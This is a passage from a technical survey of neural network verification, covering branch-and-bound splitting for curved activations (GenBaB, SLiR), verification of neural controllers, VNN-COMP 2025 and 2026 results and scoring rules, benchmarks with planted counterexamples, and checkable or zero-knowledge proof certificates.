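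To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the lower bound that would result from splitting each candidate. A trial split changes only the lines of the operations that directly follow the neuron, so the verifier recomputes those lines to get a bound in terms of the neuron's pre-activation $z$, such as $0.4z + 0.1$. It then replaces $z$ with a linear bound in terms of the input, which it stored when computing the intermediate bounds at the root. This avoids a slow full backward pass. If the stored bound is $z \ge x_1 + 0.5$, the substitution gives $0.4x_1 + 0.3$, whose minimum over $[-1, 1]$ is $-0.1$. A direct extension of BaBSR would ignore the term in $z$ and estimate $0.1$, wrongly suggesting that the split closes the node.

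Shi and colleagues tested both choices on classifiers of colour photographs. They excluded images that plain CROWN could certify and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. The table shows how many of these were certified, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. A network marked 4 × 100 has four layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | No splitting | Extended BaBSR, midpoint | Stored bounds, midpoint | Stored bounds, table (GenBaB) |
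|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 × 500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the gain on the sigmoid, tanh and sine networks came from the better estimate. The table of splitting points mattered most for GeLU, but on the larger GeLU network the two changes together did no better than the simple version. Wider networks gained less from splitting, as the two sine rows show.

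The power-flow benchmark is closer to a practical application. A network takes electricity demand as input and outputs a plan for running the power plants, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that contain sines, products and squares. An attack disproved one of the 23 properties. GenBaB proved the other 22, while only 16 could be proved without splitting. However, this network also contains ReLUs, and using the new estimate to split only the ReLUs proved 21. On four small image Transformers, splitting only ReLUs verified 47 to 70 images per network, and splitting curved operations as well added only one or two more. Splitting helped all of these models a lot, but most of the benefit came from splitting the ReLUs.

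GenBaB also made no difference on two of eight older digit networks. On a sigmoid network with nine layers, α,β-CROWN certified 62 of 100 images with or without splitting, although the attack showed that at most 92 could be certified correctly. Shi and colleagues suspect that the bounds at the root were too loose for splitting to help. They also note that an extension to Marabou reportedly certified 96 images for this network, so at least four of those certifications must be wrong.

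### Shifting a line until it is valid

Each new activation used to need its own derivation of valid lines. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replaced these with one procedure, called SLiR. It fixes a slope $m$ and moves the line up just far enough to clear the function $g$:

$$b(m) = \max_{l \le z \le u} \bigl( g(z) - m z \bigr), \qquad g(z) \le m z + b(m).$$

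Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the lower line. Every slope gives a valid line, so the verifier can tune the slope using gradients without rechecking soundness.

For tanh, the maximum occurs at an end of the interval or where the curve has slope $m$, which is where $\tanh(z) = \pm\sqrt{1 - m}$. On the interval $[-2, 2]$ with $m = 0.5$, the curve has this slope at $z = \pm 0.88$. The largest of the four candidate values is 0.266, so the upper line is $0.5z + 0.266$. With $m = 0.7$, the maximum is at the left end and the line is $0.7z + 0.436$. This line is valid, but the earlier line with slope 0.582 is lower everywhere except at that end. SLiR therefore restricts the slope to the range found on the function's convex hull, here from 0.071 to 0.582.

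Some activations, including GeLU, have no formula for the points with a given slope. For these, SLiR first encloses the function between two piecewise linear functions. It builds this enclosure once, before tuning, and needs only a limit on how steep the original function can be. It then finds $b(m)$ by checking the ends of the segments.

The main comparison used 100 digit images per network and no branch and bound. The table includes GeLU and four activations less common in the verification literature. "Best other tool" is the highest count among three earlier methods for general activations, none of which tune their bounding lines. Times are total seconds for all images on four processor cores.

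| Activation | α-CROWN | Seconds | Best other tool | SLiR | Seconds | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 70 | 3,488 | 73 | 75 | 5,794 | 92 |
| Swish | 47 | 3,959 | 76 | 76 | 5,860 | 86 |
| Mish | 6 | 16,172 | 28 | 66 | 6,213 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 9 | 3,625 | 11 | 86 | 6,940 | 95 |
| AtanSq | 3 | 4,868 | 16 | 25 | 6,808 | 88 |

SLiR's largest gain over the best earlier tool was on LiSHT, defined as $z\tanh(z)$, where it certified 7.8 times as many images. α-CROWN breaks such a function into simpler operations and relaxes each one separately, which loosens the result. For Mish, the long chain of operations also makes α-CROWN slower than SLiR. On Swish, SLiR only matched the best earlier tool. For sigmoid and tanh, α-CROWN uses hand-derived lines. It certified 33 and 20 images on two other networks, while SLiR certified 33 and 21 but took about 1.5 times as long. No method certified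 any colour photographs for LiSHT.

When Kern and colleagues removed the restriction on slopes, SLiR certified 79 images on LiSHT instead of 86. They also report that SLiR needs less code than α-CROWN, with 154 lines instead of 1,340 for the activations that both tools support.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A neural controller takes the state of a physical system as input, such as the position and heading of a vehicle, and outputs an action. The system's equations then give the next state, often using sines and products. The verification problem therefore has curved terms even when the controller uses only ReLUs. If the property covers 50 time steps, the verifier can chain 50 copies of the controller and the equations into one graph, and their errors accumulate.

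Stability proofs also involve the zero-margin case. They typically use a Lyapunov function $V$, which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium and must decrease at every step. The system doesn't move at the equilibrium, so the decrease there is exactly zero. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance for discrete-time systems and exclude a small region around the equilibrium for continuous-time systems. The continuous-time proof shows that the system enters that region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the equilibrium.

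*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, applies branch and bound to the whole chain. Its method, CLIPPER, first encloses the system's equations between two piecewise linear surfaces on a grid of states. It then places one plane below the lower surface and one above the upper surface, shifting each until it clears every grid point. This is SLiR's idea in several dimensions, and the slopes can again be tuned. CLIPPER can split a neuron of the controller, or the range of a state variable at any time step. A split at step 15, for example, tightens every later bound without dividing the initial states.

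State splits tighten the planes but don't move the two surfaces, so the distance between the surfaces limits the precision unless the verifier builds a finer grid.

The evaluation used 12 problems from a 2025 competition on neural control systems, converted to discrete time steps, so the results do not cover what happens between steps. CLIPPER solved ten, proving six properties and computing the reachable states for four systems whose properties are false. CORA, an established tool that represents sets of states with shapes called zonotopes, solved eight. Two tools that use mixed-integer programs could handle only four problems, mostly because their encodings require ReLU controllers. On those four, CLIPPER was 3.5 to about 1,000 times faster.

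CORA was faster than CLIPPER on a model of a unicycle (13 seconds against 79) and on both navigation problems. In these systems the set of reachable states rotates, and CORA's zonotopes can tilt with it, unlike CLIPPER's boxes. CORA failed on the airplane problem, which has 12 state variables, and CLIPPER solved it in 15 seconds. Neither tool solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

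In one ablation on the unicycle, relaxing each sine and product separately gave a reachable set with 3.3 times less volume but took 7 times as long. By the break-even rule, the tighter version would have to eliminate more than six sevenths of the subproblems to save time. The volume overstates the improvement, because the unicycle has four state variables, and a four-dimensional box with 3.3 times less volume has sides only about a quarter shorter. The ablation didn't split the problem, so it doesn't show how many subproblems would be eliminated. In another test, splitting states at later steps gave a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

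### Nonlinear subproblems or finer splits

Curved activations make nonlinear programs easier to solve. Tanh has no kink, so a solver such as Ipopt can handle the network without complementarity constraints. The result is still only an upper bound, and E-Globe's guarantee for each phase pattern no longer applies, because tanh has no phases. Curved activations are a bigger problem for mixed-integer programs, which can only approximate a curve with straight pieces.

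A verifier can also use a curved lower bound. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded an activation below with a parabola and above with a straight line. With suitable choices, the last step becomes a convex quadratic program, which gradient descent solved in a few iterations. On small two-layer networks, the certified radii were among the largest of the methods they compared. But gradient descent that stops early returns a value above the minimum, so a strict proof also needs a dual bound. In deeper networks, the parabolas cover only the last layers, and the other layers still rely on intervals.

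The case for finer splitting is strongest in control problems, which usually have between 2 and 12 inputs, few enough for input splitting. Li and colleagues argue that general-purpose nonlinear, integer and semidefinite solvers scale poorly on these problems because they make little use of GPUs. The timings of the two integer-programming tools support that argument. CORA's timings on the unicycle show that describing the set better can still help more than splitting it into more pieces.

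Verifiers for image classifiers rely on splitting neurons, and splitting a curved neuron removes only part of its error, so a tighter relaxation can help more than it does for ReLUs. The gains measured so far have come from better linear bounds. SLiR certified 86 images on LiSHT, compared with 9 for α-CROWN, without any splitting or nonlinear programming. None of these experiments used a nonlinear solver at the branch-and-bound nodes of a network with curved activations. The nine-layer sigmoid network would be a good place to test one, since splitting didn't help there and as many as 30 images remain undecided.

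## What the head-to-head comparisons show

Most of the timings so far come from developers testing their own methods. In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, the organisers run every tool on the same problems. The latest round took place in Lisbon in July 2026, with 13 tools. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 properties. The table gives some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report. Tools receive a penalty for a wrong answer or a claimed counterexample that fails the organisers' check.

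| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools finished and the regular track had 16 benchmarks. It scored 1,566.9, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4, and solved 2,575 properties. That year the organisers observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on one design, branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a GPU. In 2026 they reported the same pattern.

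Vibecheck fits it too. Developers at Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines tuned linear bounds with a GPU search, an integer program and two other ways of enclosing sets of values. It solved 98 percent as many properties as the winner.

### What the scores reward

Each team chooses one of three cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the others have fewer cores and a GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used the machine with 32 cores and a 24 GB GPU. PyRAT had competed without a GPU in 2025.

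Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which are supposed to add up to no more than six hours. In 2026 the average limit was 141 seconds per property. It was 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers and 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers. Many of the semidefinite programs described earlier would have exceeded these limits on a single property.

Neither competition gave a bonus for speed. The tool with the most points on a benchmark got 100, and the others got a proportional share, so one property was worth 8.3 points in a set of 12 control problems but only 0.09 among the 1,080 sentence properties. A negative total counted as zero. NeuralSAT had 86 penalties on the sentence classifiers and scored zero there. If those 86 answers had been timeouts, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

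The winner, α,β-CROWN, finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 38.9 of those points came from a traffic sign benchmark on which no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN scored higher there because it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, which is little evidence of whose lower bounds were better.

### Comparing tools is not comparing bounds

The ranking compares whole verifiers. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, clipping and, on small networks, integer programming, so CROWN's static linear bounds alone don't account for its win.

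SuperSimple shows how many properties linear bounds can prove without branch and bound. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote it as a baseline. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. Of the properties that the winner proved, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121 on malware classification, 53 of 64 on distorted digits, 54 of 139 on the aircraft networks, and none on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

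Those two zeros arose because the proposers had already removed every property that plain CROWN could prove, to make the benchmarks harder. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so α-CROWN may have had too little time. The proposers applied a similar filter to a benchmark of image Transformers. Such filtering suits a competition, but the results then don't show how often a single pass is enough, and they leave out the easy properties on which a slower method wastes its extra time.

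Bright, a new verifier still under development, gives a rough idea of how much the implementation matters. It uses the same kind of bounds as β-CROWN inside branch and bound, and its developers mention no cuts or clipping. The last two columns come from the earlier experiments on BICCOS, in which the same program ran with and without cuts.

| Benchmark | Bright, 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | β-CROWN, no cuts | BICCOS |
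|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 89 | 127 | 119 | 125 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 104 | 139 | 135 | 140 |

Adding cuts to one program produced five or six more proofs, while two programs with similar bounds and no cuts differed by about 30 proofs. The machines were different, so the comparison is loose, but code and tuning seem to have mattered more than the choice of relaxation. A program's rank is therefore weak evidence for or against the bound it uses.

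Tool developers also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in 2026, one of them with partners. Those seven don't explain its win, because Vibecheck scored slightly more on them, 646 points to 644. Another benchmark may have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because Kaulen chose the benchmark's 60 properties by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, including 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

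The benchmarks may also favor linear methods as a whole. The image benchmarks mostly limit each pixel separately, so the allowed inputs form a box, whereas the best results for fast semidefinite bounds are on Euclidean balls. None of the 13 tools lists a semidefinite relaxation or an exact nonlinear program among its methods, so the competition provides no evidence against either.

SobolBox was the closest entry to a local nonlinear solver. It samples inputs, improves the worst ones with a local optimiser, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks in 2026, because the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless someone produces a valid counterexample.

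### Counterexamples on the borderline

In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published two sets of results, one with an exact check and one with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Tool | Score, exact | Penalties | Score, with tolerance | Penalties |
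|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

A more lenient check produced more penalties because each time it accepts a new counterexample, other tools' proofs of that property count as wrong. NNV, for example, lost 19 proofs and gained 19 penalties. Some of those proofs may have been correct, since a property can hold exactly but fail when the tolerance relaxes its constraints.

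The 2026 rules allow a tolerance only on the output. If a counterexample's output misses a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise other tools. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. For example, in property A, $f_A$ is exactly 0 at the origin, so a tool that submitted the origin as a counterexample and a tool that proved the property would both score 10.

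### Wrong proofs that nobody can contradict

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 image Transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. ACT's Transformer results may be right, but the competition could hardly have exposed an error in them, because the proposers had removed the properties for which an attack found a counterexample. If the organisers withdrew those results, the winner's score would rise by 38.5 points.

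*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou also reported 100 percent on this benchmark in 2023, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Their remedy is to train networks with counterexamples planted in them. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify a chosen input, but only by a small margin, because a counterexample with a large margin would be easy to find. The other part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else. It reuses attacks from several recent rounds, since training against only the newest one kept undoing earlier progress. About half the inputs get no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false. The set had 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

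The 2026 competition included a later version with 60 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties and found 45 counterexamples, more than any other tool, but a penalty on the remaining property put it behind Vibecheck. NeuralSAT had eight penalties. These tests reveal faults in programs, but a program that passes may still have faults they missed. They also don't show that one kind of relaxation is more trustworthy than another.

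### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but checking a claim that none exists requires a proof from the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to produce such proofs for verifiers that solve linear programs and split cases. Each proof is a copy of the search tree, with multipliers at each leaf that show the leaf's constraints contradict one another.

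For property B, take the leaf where both neurons are active. A counterexample there would need $2.5 - 2x_1 < 0$, and therefore $-2x_1 \le -2.5$. The input box requires $x_1 \le 1$. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives $0 \le -0.5$, which is impossible, so the multipliers 1 and 2 close the leaf. In general, for constraints $Ax \le b$, the checker confirms that

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = 0, \qquad \lambda^\top b < 0.$$

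The check takes only multiplication and addition. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) requires the check's conditions to hold in rational arithmetic, which removes rounding from the check itself.

Tighter bounds can reduce the number of leaves in a certificate, an advantage that running times don't measure. The certificate for property B has only three leaves. On the Base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR averaged about 510,000 branches, so a certificate would need roughly 255,000 leaves. A smaller tree would leave less to check, provided that the method could also justify each cut it used. No method can guarantee short certificates for every true property unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt.

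The bounding methods differ in what a checker would need to verify their results. For linear bounds, the slopes α and multipliers β are enough, because the checker can use them to repeat the backward pass without relying on the optimiser. A semidefinite bound requires its multipliers and a proof that the certificate matrix is positive semidefinite. A local nonlinear solve gives a checkable answer only when it finds a counterexample.

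The checker must also be correct. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, but a checker can be small enough to prove correct, and one with a formal proof already exists. *TorchLean* (2026) checks CROWN-style certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its developers were still working on the full α,β-CROWN optimisation and search. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers have made that a long-term goal.

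A proof about an idealised network that computes in exact arithmetic does not verify the deployed program, which uses floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses the program itself, with 912 verification tasks written in C for networks of up to 170,000 parameters. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own bound calculations, but its developers claim this only for runs on a CPU.

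CROWN's simplicity also makes it possible to prove a property of a network whose weights are secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which lets a company prove that its classifier is robust around a given input without disclosing the weights. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs CROWN in the ordinary way and proves only that the results are valid.

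PANDA shows that a neuron's lines are valid over its whole interval by checking four inequalities at single points, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for good lines inside the proof. For example, checking a ReLU's upper line at the two ends of the interval is enough because the function is convex. PANDA took 5 minutes to produce a proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters and 10 seconds to check it. An earlier private system for a related fairness property handled about 100 parameters. PANDA works with scaled integers, so rounding may still make the certified calculation differ from the deployed network's. It also certifies only what CROWN can prove without splitting.

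### The missing experiment

To find out which bound is worth the computation it takes, someone would have to take one verifier and change only the method that bounds each node. The networks, machine, time limit, attack, branching rule and treatment of intermediate bounds would stay the same. β-CROWN would be the baseline, and the other versions would add joint constraints, clipping, a fast semidefinite bound or an occasional nonlinear solve.

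The test set should include properties that plain CROWN can prove, and input regions that are Euclidean balls as well as boxes. Results at time limits of one minute, ten minutes and an hour would show whether a slow bound does worse at all three or only needs more time.

For every property, the experiment should report the number of nodes and the time per node, which the competition reports leave out. It should list timeouts in a separate column. A second round could let each version use its own best branching rule and batch size, since a shared rule would disadvantage a method such as MN-BaB.

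Parts of this experiment have been done. De Palma and colleagues tested three bounds on the margin in the same verifier, and the BICCOS experiments compared three versions of α,β-CROWN on one machine. Neither included a semidefinite bound or a nonlinear program.
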